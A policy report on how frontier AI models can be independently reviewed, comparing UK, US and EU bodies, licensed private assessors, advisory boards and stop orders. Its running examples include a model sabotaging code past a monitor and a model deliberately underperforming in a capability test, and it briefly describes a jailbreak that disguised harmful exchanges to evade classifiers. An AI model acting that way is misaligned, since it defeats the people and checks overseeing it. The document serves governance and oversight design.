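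A reviewer's own past advice is a problem mainly for AISI, which helps companies improve their safeguards and supports their safety decisions. Suppose that in March AISI tests the code monitor from the hypothetical case, suggests two changes and tells the company that the result looks adequate. In June a researcher objects that the monitor misses too much sabotage. If the same AISI team handles the objection, it has to decide whether its own advice was wrong. To avoid this, the NRC keeps people who helped form a disputed position off the panel where possible. AISI is probably large enough to do the same, but a much smaller body might have only two or three people who understand monitors, and they might all have worked on the original advice.

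### CAISSI in late 2026

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In July, Transformer put the year's total at about $15 million, because the centre also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. The discussion draft that became the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million.

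The centre has had no permanent head since July. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became director. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. A Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November the post was still vacant, and the director of NIST was doing both jobs.

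The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In June, officials told it to pause public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The order set up a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, supported the security work but asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Members of Congress asked about the pause again in August, and it had not ended by November.

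Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press does not report that anyone has done so, but outsiders would have trouble noticing while the findings stay unpublished.

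Others reply that being closer to President Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June give this argument some support, since the president listened to the people who decided what to do about Anthropic's models and not to the centre. In July the White House also left the centre out of Gold Eagle, its programme for coordinating reports of software flaws.

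British experience supports the argument too. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and according to Transformer, AISI has more influence across government than its American counterpart, CAISSI. Yet AISI publishes results that companies and ministers may find uncomfortable, such as its December report on OpenAI's models. Closeness to political leaders is less dangerous when the reviewer can publish and its director can expect to keep the job. CAISSI has neither protection. If it told the White House that a favoured company's release was dangerous, it would have no secure way to tell anyone else.

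Congress could reduce the risk by writing the centre's duties into law, as the AI Security and Innovation Act would. This would make the centre harder to sideline or abolish, but the protection would be incomplete if its director were still easy to dismiss. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War, because Commerce's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning about a profitable product. A defence or energy department would have other reasons to want powerful models, so a move might only replace one conflict of interest with another.

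### AISI and the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office can compel companies but has far fewer specialists than AISI, which has staff, money and access but no such power.

| | CAISSI | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | About 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety |
| Money | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years | £66 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
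| Access to models | By agreement with companies | By agreement, often before release | Can demand it |
| Legal footing | Not a regulator, and no law sets out its duties | Research organisation inside a government department | Regulator under the EU AI Act |

AISI had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It says it now has priority access to a share of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power (AI Security Institute). These resources have produced results. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had discovered.

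In July 2026, AISI warned that cheap tests can make a model look less capable than it is and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports. However, running the model isn't always the main cost. At the median prices AISI gave for its Zero Energy test, all 23 completed runs of the two newest OpenAI models would have cost about $7,000, which even CAISSI could afford. Designing a realistic network and interpreting what the models did take skilled staff, and CAISSI has few.

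The EU AI Office has 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, but many of them do other work, such as promoting AI in industry. When enforcement began in August, the unit responsible for the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that this unit and the one for regulation and compliance had 71 people combined, and that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts across the two in 2027. Filling those posts would bring the two units to about 111 people. The policy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office can get help from the EU's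 cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic offered access to Mythos, but few independent evaluators anywhere can assess a frontier model.

The office in Brussels also has limited political independence, because it belongs to the Commission. A decision against a large American company could become part of a trade dispute, whatever the technical staff thought of the model.

### What AISI can do without legal powers

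AISI's founding document ruled out certifying models as safe, and in 2024 AISI made the same point about individual tests. According to a summary by techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, AISI intended its evaluations as early warnings, not as stamps marking a system "safe" or "unsafe", and called itself a "supplementary layer of oversight".

This caution suits AISI's position, because a certificate would mean little if the company could choose what the certifier saw. It also means that a researcher who objects to a release after AISI has tested the model isn't contradicting an official verdict. AISI may have tested for cyberattack skills and found few, while the researcher is worried about a monitor that AISI never saw. The company would not address that worry by replying that AISI had tested the model.

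Voluntary cooperation has worked fairly well for finding vulnerabilities, since a company would usually rather learn about a flaw from AISI than from a criminal. A company may have less reason to cooperate when the objection comes from its own staff. If AISI asks for records that might show that next week's launch is dangerous, the company may lose money by supplying them, and it can legally refuse. AISI could then limit its conclusion to what it had seen or ask ministers to intervene, but if it pressed too hard, the company might give it less time with the next model.

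It would help if a developer agreed, before any dispute, to give AISI access to test records and named staff within, say, two working days of any objection that AISI considered serious. The company could still withdraw, but doing so in the middle of a case would be more conspicuous than refusing a single request.

### Private assessors under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give most of the regular work to licensed private assessors, called IVOs. An IVO would assess whether its client's safety framework, management and safeguards kept catastrophic risk acceptably low, which is a broader job than checking whether the company followed its own rules.

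Only "very large" developers would need one. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* defines these as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. Developers with at least $1 billion in such spending and more than $50 million in revenue would need an annual audit, but the auditor would check only whether they had complied with their own framework. A researcher at one of these companies who thought the framework itself was too weak could not expect the auditor to examine that claim.

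To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its methods and its staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate, and could take advice from expert panels. An IVO could subcontract specialised work but would remain responsible for the result. A general auditing firm could, for example, hire a small group that knows how to test for deception.

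The developer would have to give the IVO prompt access to unredacted materials, records, systems and staff. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but only narrow ones to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A company that withheld access would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. That would hurt the smallest company the rule covers, which takes in about $4.6 million a day on average, but it might have little effect on a much larger developer.

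The IVO would decide how often to report, within the bill's six-month limit, and each report would start the same cycle:

1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The report describes any weaknesses and recommends corrections, and the lead assessor certifies that it leaves out nothing material.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the IVO in writing what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations.
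3. Within seven days of receiving that reply, the IVO gives the company a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings, together with the IVO's opinion. By the same deadline, it publishes a redacted version of the report.

In the first step, the company and the government receive the findings at the same time, so the company cannot soften them first. However, the government might not see the IVO's opinion of the company's reply for another month, and the bill itself does not require the company to adopt the recommendations.

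If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would send a supplemental report, which would start a faster cycle. The company would have seven days to reply, and the IVO would have another seven to give its opinion. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Under Secretary could order extra assessments, which might also check whether the company had made its corrections. Under the bill before the U.S. Congress, the order could go to the developer or to "a licensed IVO", which seems to allow a different assessor to repeat the work of the one the company chose. The bill sets no deadline for these assessments and does not specify who would pay if a different IVO did one.

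The first IVO report might arrive two years or more after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire an IVO, which might take six months to produce its first report.

Private reviewers will start work sooner under a voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). At a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January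 2027. The external auditors won't need a licence, so each company can decide who is qualified.

### When the company chooses its own assessor

An assessor that depends on the company for income has a reason to please it. If an IVO has three clients that each pay $20 million a year, an angry client can cut its revenue by a third by switching assessors. Only a handful of companies would meet the "very large" threshold, so an assessor known for being strict might struggle to replace a lost client.

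In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commercial auditor argued that the White House accord needs rules for auditors, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting those that do the work properly. The auditor would benefit from such rules, but the point is sound, because a company that can hire any auditor can choose the least thorough one.

The FRONTIER Act would deal with the conflict mainly through licensing. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest, make IVOs disclose their funding and require them to audit their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. An IVO would lose its licence if a change compromised its independence. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on whether IVOs were independent and what threatened that independence.

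The bill's clearest prohibitions apply to compliance auditors, not to IVOs. A developer may not hire a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The Under Secretary could extend both bans to IVOs by regulation, but a later Under Secretary could weaken that regulation. The bill also lets a developer change its IVO as often as it likes. American law on company accounts is stricter in one respect, since it makes the lead partner on an audit step down after five years.

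One licensing rule would encourage IVOs to be candid. If a model that an IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, the IVO would lose its licence unless it had identified the problem, recommended adequate corrections and could show that the company had failed to make them. An IVO that heard a serious objection from an employee would therefore have good reason to put it in writing, even if the client disliked it. It would also have reason to admit its own mistakes, because a problem identified in a supplemental report still counts as identified. But IVOs might protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the important ones hard to pick out.

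Lawsuits would put little extra pressure on IVOs. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some immunity, few firms could buy insurance against a billion-dollar disaster, and there might be no IVOs. Under the bill, though, an IVO that was merely careless would risk its licence and reputation but would not have to pay damages for such losses.

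Legislators could break the link between assessor and client by having the government assign IVOs and pay them from a levy on developers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and gets its money from the firms it regulates. No single company could dismiss such a body, but the companies might control it together.

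### Hiring specialists and keeping them impartial

Most people who know how frontier models work have worked for a company that makes them, or could get a job at one. AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung ran OpenAI's governance team. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, led work on model alignment at OpenAI. A body that refused to hire such people would avoid many conflicts of interest but might not understand the objections it received.

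Governments cannot match the companies' pay. Ordinary US civil service salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025, and AISI advertised technical posts that year at up to about £145,000. OpenAI and Anthropic were advertising research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, and their staff usually also receive shares. Some people accept less money because the work interests them or they want to serve the public. AISI's early access to unreleased models helps it recruit, but it loses that advantage if companies stop cooperating. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the European Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds and attracted some leading researchers, including Jan Brauner from Oxford, but still had trouble filling posts.

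The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, which means staying out of the case. US criminal law forbids federal employees from taking part in a specific matter that would affect their own finances. Ethics rules also generally bar them from cases involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. After leaving government, they may take a job at a company but may never represent it before the government in a specific case they worked on. British officials may need permission to accept certain outside jobs.

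Shares make recusal harder in AI than these rules suggest. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for a review body may own Anthropic shares, and a finding that delayed an OpenAI release could raise the value of those shares. Stepping aside only from Anthropic's cases would therefore not be enough. The body should make reviewers sell their shares in every frontier developer, and bar those who can't from all decisions about individual companies.

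Recusal can also leave a small body with too few people to do the work. Suppose it has six people who can judge a monitor, but two recently left the company concerned, one owns shares in a competitor and one advised on the original design. That leaves two, and the review stops if either is away. Sharing a list of cleared specialists with AISI or a university would cost less than hiring enough people to cover every conflict.

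Burns's removal shows what can happen when politicians judge conflicts of interest case by case. The White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Financial Express article *Who is Chris Fall?*. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. A director who had to avoid Anthropic's cases would have missed much of the centre's most important work, but the White House could have handed those cases to a deputy. Because it dismissed the director within days over a former employer, other specialists can see that they could lose their job for having come from the wrong company.

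### Government reviewers compared with private ones

An IVO could usually start sooner because it would already have access to the company's systems and staff. If it learned of the researcher's objection to the monitor one morning, it could ask for the test results that afternoon, while AISI would have to negotiate and the EU AI Office would have to draft a formal demand. But the bill gives employees no direct way to contact an IVO, so the government would first have to pass the objection on.

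Private assessors can pay more and hire faster, which should help them attract specialists in model behaviour. Government reviewers have the advantage when the evidence is secret. The AI Security Institute, in explaining how it chooses what to test, argues that state evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information. A private firm can test how well a model explains nuclear physics, but it may not know which details would help someone build a weapon.

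Both kinds of reviewer have a reason to please someone, whether an IVO's client or a government body's ministers. Licensing would also expose IVOs to political pressure, since the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who grants and revokes their licences. An IVO whose licence was under review might approve a release the administration wanted without being ordered to.

Using both would make it harder for any one interest to control the answer. In the case of the monitor, the company's IVO could collect the records within a day or two. Government specialists, or an IVO that had never worked for the company, could then repeat the test on the 40 pieces of sabotaged code and check the first assessor's conclusion. For a model due to start work in ten working days, the Under Secretary would have to set a deadline in the order. Someone in the government would also need enough technical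 knowledge to recognise by the second or third day that the objection deserved one.

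## Review that advises: recommendations, publication and the duty to explain

Suppose the government's specialists finish on the eighth day and agree with the researcher that the monitor and the engineers would miss too much sabotage. They recommend keeping the new model away from the code for the company's security systems until the monitor improves. If the review is advisory, the company may lawfully ignore them and start on schedule. The pressure on it to listen depends mainly on who else sees the advice and whether the company has to answer it. From weakest to strongest, the review body could respond in four ways:

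| Response | Who sees it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Private feedback | The company | Nothing |
| Reply to the objector | The company and the employee who objected | Nothing |
| Published opinion | Everyone | Nothing, though customers, investors and legislators may ask questions |
| Comply or explain | Everyone, if the law requires publication | Follow the recommendation or give reasons for refusing it |

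### Private feedback from AISI

AISI relies heavily on telling companies privately what its tests found while there is still time to fix any problems. In February 2024 the British government said it expected developers to act on any risks before launch.

Some of the clearest documented results date from 2025. That September, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with AISI and its American counterpart. Since May, AISI had been attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in two OpenAI products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its policies and giving its classifiers extra training.

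Anthropic let both institutes test early versions of its classifiers. The government testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a safeguard for many different harmful requests. It disguised the harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguard system, because a patch for that one method would not have stopped similar ones. The American centre also found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

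Private feedback suits flaws like these, since publishing them before they are fixed would help attackers. The companies wrote both accounts and chose what to include, and neither describes a case where AISI advised a delay and the company disagreed. Engineers can check whether a jailbreak works, and fixing it may take only a few days, so companies' readiness to fix jailbreaks is weak evidence that they would follow private advice to delay a model over a contested objection.

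### The confidential American review

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, set up a more secretive form of private feedback. Trump had rejected an earlier draft on 21 May, hours before the planned signing, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He said he did not want the government to slow innovation.

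The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with these parts:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
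3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days thus come before a limited release to partners, which may itself come well before the public release. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval, so a developer can skip the process or ignore the result. (The government had other means of stopping a release, as it showed the same month when it blocked two of Anthropic's models.)

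The agencies met their deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders did not know what standards the government was asking companies to meet. Neither the government nor the company has to publish the results of a review or even say whether one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

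This review added to the testing agreements CAISI already had with companies. By May 2026, all five leading American developers had signed one and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre's public reports have been on hold since June, so outsiders can learn little about either process.

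An employee might not learn much more. The researcher who thinks a model deliberately did badly in a test of its hacking skills has a concern within the order's scope, but the order gives staff no way to submit an objection and does not require anyone to answer one. The agencies may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", so the researcher might see the result if the agencies and the company both agreed. Otherwise the only clues would be a postponed release or a new restriction, and either could have another cause. The order also states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so the researcher could not go to court for an answer.

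The researcher who objects to the code monitor is even worse off, because that objection concerns a safeguard for internal use, while the order deals with cyber abilities before release.

The government has good reasons to keep the test itself secret, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test and an attacker could learn from it what the government looks for. Those reasons don't apply to the procedure or to a list of the models that have been through it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to publish the framework.

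### Answering the employee and the public

Replying to the objector takes little more work than giving private feedback. The NRC sends plant workers a reply at the end of each case, and the EU AI Office has promised feedback to people who use its reporting tool. In the monitor case, the reviewers could tell the researcher that they had confirmed the nine misses, thought the engineers' checks too hurried and advised the company to restrict the model's access. The researcher could then correct the reviewers if they had misunderstood the test, and would know if the company had falsely told its staff that the government was satisfied.

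Confidentiality is a limited obstacle to answering the researcher, who already works at the company and knows many of its secrets. The review body would mainly have to leave out classified material, what colleagues had said in confidence and records the researcher had no permission to see. A reply would still put only modest pressure on the company, because the researcher could take it to the board but probably could not publish it without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

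A published opinion reaches people with more influence over the company than an advisory reviewer has. Customers can postpone buying a model, investors can ask about the risk, and legislators can summon the company's executives. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports work this way, although Anthropic could have vetoed at least one of them. A government body would need the right to publish its conclusion without the company's consent. It could use a confidential annex for details that would help an attacker.

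Publication probably works better for model releases than for internal use of models. A bank can refuse to buy a model that AISI has criticised, but has no say in whether a developer uses another model to write its own code. Investors are the outsiders with the most influence over that decision, and they may want the company to go faster. Public criticism also doesn't oblige the company to reply, so it can wait if it expects the story to fade within a week.

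### How comply or explain works at nuclear weapons sites

The fullest working example of comply or explain is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises the US Energy Department on the safety of its nuclear weapons sites. The department both owns these sites and regulates their safety. Congress created the Board in 1988, after the department had spent years putting weapons production ahead of safety and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had damaged public trust. The Board has five seats, and no more than three members may belong to the same party.

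The Board cannot make rules or impose penalties, but the law requires the department to answer it:

1. The Board publishes a recommendation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
2. The Energy Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, unless the Board allows more time. The Secretary must publish the reasons and report them to Congress.
3. If the Secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to produce a plan, with a possible 45-day extension, and then a year to carry it out. If the work takes longer, the Secretary must explain the delay to Congress.
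4. If the Secretary rejects any part, the Board must either reaffirm the recommendation or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision and must again publish the reasons and send them to Congress.

The Board can also demand a report or briefing on any safety question, and the Secretary must provide it. Its staff of about 110 includes inspectors who work permanently at five of the department's ten sites and publish weekly reports, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The Department of Energy (2026) told Congress that in the 2025 financial year it gave the Board more than 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests.

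In June 2025, for example, the Board demanded a report and a briefing on ageing hoists at an underground nuclear waste store in New Mexico, which workers would need in order to escape in an emergency. At the briefing in September, the department agreed that the hoists' reliability was a concern but denied that they were a safety problem. The Board did not persuade the department on safety, but it forced the department to state its position on the record. An AI review body with the same power could demand the monitor's test results and the company's view of them, even if it could not stop the company from using the model.

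### Recommendation 2020-1

The limits of the process are clearer in a dispute that began in August 2018, when the department proposed changes to its main nuclear safety rule. Every year, contractors had to send the department an updated safety analysis for each plant, setting out the hazards and the measures that control them. The department had to approve each update, and it wanted to drop that requirement. The Board thought this would make it harder to ensure that the documents matched the plants. On 21 February 2020 it issued Recommendation 2020-1, which asked the department to keep the annual approval for the time being and to strengthen the rule in other ways.

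The Energy Secretary, Dan Brouillette, replied on 11 June, 90 days after the recommendation appeared in the Federal Register. The Department of Energy's *DOE Response to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2020-1* (2020) rejected eight of the recommendation's 11 parts and partly accepted the other three, giving a reason for each. It argued that the annual approval in effect made contractors submit the same changes twice, because they already needed permission before making any change that raised a new safety question.

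That is a real argument, which the Board could examine and answer. Some of the other reasons were weaker. The department rejected five parts because it was already considering those subjects in its revision of the rule, and three because they fell outside the revision. An official who wanted to avoid a recommendation could nearly always give one of those two reasons.

In October 2020, while the disagreement was still open, the department issued the new rule without the annual approval requirement. The Board had no power to make it wait. On 1 June 2021 the Board reaffirmed and revised its recommendation, asking for regular reviews of the safety documents instead of annual approval.

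By then the new president, Joe Biden, had appointed Jennifer Granholm as Energy Secretary. She accepted all 13 parts of the revised version on 8 September, after more than three months, although the statute allows 30 days. The Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2021) also shows how little an acceptance can commit a department to. Granholm still thought the existing rule gave adequate protection. The department accepted three parts that called for changes to the rule, but with the caveat that it "cannot commit to a specific outcome" when it next revised the rule. It accepted another part but denied that any safety concern lay behind it.

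The department had completed 11 of its plan's 17 milestones by October 2024. It then reported delays to three more. By the end of September 2025, over five and a half years after the original recommendation, it had paused work on its safety standards while it dealt with new executive orders.

The duty to explain produced a public record of who had refused what and why, and the department did much of the work, including everything it had planned on ageing buildings and equipment. It is unclear how much the Board's persistence contributed to the change of answer in 2021, because the Secretary and the president had also changed. Work on the Board's other recommendations has been slow too. The department took almost five years to finish its work on a 2019 recommendation about the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, and the Board closed the case in January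 2025. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a coalition of campaign groups, credits past recommendations with preventing accidents and saving millions of dollars, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*.

### How the department restricted its adviser

In 2017 a council of national laboratory directors complained that the department had let the Board become its de facto regulator. The department agreed that the boundary between its role and the Board's had blurred, and in May 2018 it issued Order 140.1, which changed how its staff and contractors dealt with the Board. The Board saw a draft less than three weeks before the order was issued.

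GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) compared the order with the law that created the Board and found several conflicts. The law gave the Board access to whatever information it considered necessary, but the order left out the words that let the Board decide what was necessary. The order also let officials withhold drafts and internal deliberations, and it exempted facilities in the department's lower hazard categories. It defined "public health and safety" to cover only people outside the sites, although the Board had overseen workers' safety for decades and the department had previously accepted its advice on it.

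Under the department's order, officials began in 2018 to shut the Board's staff out of internal discussions of nuclear explosive safety at Pantex, which the staff had attended since the 1990s. The department maintained that the order did not hinder the Board's work.

In December 2019 Congress sided with the Board, amending the law to confirm the Board's role in protecting workers and to limit the Secretary's grounds for refusing access. The department replaced the order in June 2020. GAO found that some disagreements about access remained and recommended a written agreement, which the Board and the department later signed.

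An AI company could use similar tactics without openly refusing to cooperate. It might classify test results as drafts, or decide that a model it only used internally was outside the review body's remit. A law creating an advisory body would need to specify that the body decides what evidence it needs, and someone would have to enforce that right. The Board could turn to Congress, which controls the department's budget. Congress has no such control over a private company, so an AI law would probably need fines for withholding evidence.

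### When the adviser has too few members

By 2025 the Board had improved its management, and GAO found that it had fully carried out 36 of 41 recommendations from outside reviewers. But in January 2025 it fell to two members, one short of the three it needs for a quorum, and one of the two had a term ending in October. The president nominates members and the Senate confirms them, and both remaining members had waited more than a year.

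GAO reported that after a year without a quorum, the Board can offer "essentially" only non-binding advice. Its recommendations were never binding, but the Secretary has to answer formal ones, and the Board would lose the power to make them. The Spokesman-Review calculated in October 2025 that the Board would lose that power by January 2026 unless the government filled the empty seats. The outgoing acting chair, Thomas Summers, said that the Board would keep some of its powers even with one member, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB authority reduced with only one member*.

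A president who dislikes an advisory board can leave its seats empty, which has much the same effect as abolishing it or rejecting its advice. To prevent this at an AI body, legislators could let members stay until their successors arrive, or let the senior technical official issue recommendations when there is no quorum.

### Comply or explain in ten working days

The Board's timetable would not help the researcher who has ten working days. If the reviewers sent their recommendation on the eighth day and the company had 45 days to answer, the model would have been writing code for weeks before the company had to give a reason. An AI law could instead require the company to answer before it goes ahead. This would not give the government a veto, because the company could reply within an hour and proceed, but an executive would have to sign a reason first.

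The law should also specify what counts as a reason. "We are considering this matter as part of a wider review" would have satisfied the Energy Department in 2020. A useful refusal would make a claim that someone could check later, such as "two engineers read every change to security code before it goes live". If time stamps showed three months later that this had not happened, the review body could publish both the promise and the result. The researcher should also receive the company's answer, since a colleague who works with the code may notice a false claim much sooner than an outsider.

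### OpenAI's proposal: compulsory evaluation without a veto

OpenAI has proposed a federal law that would combine a compulsory examination with advice the examined company may refuse. It published its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026, the same day as Trump's executive order. Two weeks later, Khan (2026) annotated the blueprint provision by provision, under the same title, for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group.

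Under the blueprint, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the centre had enough expertise and staff. CAISI would examine what the model could do, how well the safeguards worked and how much risk remained. It could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would make the decision and publish both the findings and its response to them. A statute would set a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff, equipment or time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

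This would improve considerably on the confidential review, because a company could not opt out and the public would see the findings. Khan mainly objects that "mandatory" ends up close to "advisory". She compares the evaluator to a well-funded government team of testers with a disclosure requirement attached. She thinks publicity and the threat of lawsuits might be enough for most risks. They are weakest against the worst risks, since neither can reverse a catastrophe after the release. She also credits the design for not putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. Eight days after OpenAI's publication, Anthropic instead proposed a regime in which the government could block a release.

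The deadline is the weakest part of the design. Suppose the law allows 30 days, CAISI has enough specialists for two evaluations at a time, and each takes the full 30 days. If three companies submit models in the same week, CAISI cannot finish evaluating the third in time, and its developer may release it without a completed evaluation. So the rule is least effective when the most new models are arriving. It also gives companies a reason to submit their models at busy times, and a government that wants faster releases a reason to keep CAISI short of staff. At the Energy Department, by contrast, the deadlines apply mainly to the organisation that receives the advice.

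Khan suggests matching the centre's funding to its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. A law could also require a company that went ahead after a missed deadline to state publicly that the government had not finished its evaluation. Customers could then tell an unexamined model from one that CAISI had examined and found acceptable.

The blueprint would let companies redact their own published safety reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan considers these categories broad enough to cover almost anything. She recommends that companies also file an unredacted version with a regulator, and that someone other than the company settle disputes about redactions.

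The blueprint would help employees somewhat, because it calls for protecting people from retaliation when they report "credible concerns about severe risks" to company leaders or regulators, even if no one has broken the law. But it does not define a severe risk, so a researcher could not be sure in advance that an objection qualified. It also does not require the evaluator to hear from staff or reply to them.

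The compulsory evaluation would not cover the dispute over the code monitor either, because it applies only before public release. Independent assessors would periodically examine powerful models that companies use internally and how companies monitor them, and would send their findings to CAISI. But if the company started using the model in January and the next assessment were due in March, the assessors would not read the researcher's warning for two months.

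## Review that binds: stop orders, courts and recalls

A stop order is a legal order to suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release. A government with the power to issue one could keep the new model away from the company's security code even if the company disagreed with the researcher's objection. The European Commission already has a similar power over models on the EU market. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary such a power, while a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in autumn 2026 would require the Secretary to ask a federal judge for each order.

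In all three designs, a cabinet member, a judge or the Commission makes the decision that binds the company, and any of them can reject the technical reviewers' advice.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | European Commission, through the EU AI Office |
| What they must show | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent catastrophic risk that no milder measure would prevent | That the measure is necessary and appropriate |
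| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | A federal judge in Washington | European Commission |
| How long an order lasts | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time | 45 days, unless Commerce proves its case again | No fixed limit |
| How the company can contest it | A hearing at Commerce, then a federal court | In court, when Commerce asks for the order | A hearing, then the EU courts |
| Can an employee set it in motion? | Only by persuading an official or an assessor | Only by persuading an official or an assessor | Only by persuading the office or its expert panel |

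### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Under the bill before the U.S. Congress, the Secretary could stop a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has five steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The company normally gets notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing.
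2. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately and lasts for up to 45 days.
3. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must share the evidence, show that it is adequate and decide within 30 days of the request.
4. To keep the model stopped, the Secretary must make a written finding, with facts and reasons, and issue a final order before the provisional one runs out. A final order lasts 90 days.
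5. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

This is fast enough for the monitor case. If the reviewers sent their conclusion to the Secretary on the eighth day, a provisional order could reach the company before the model started work.

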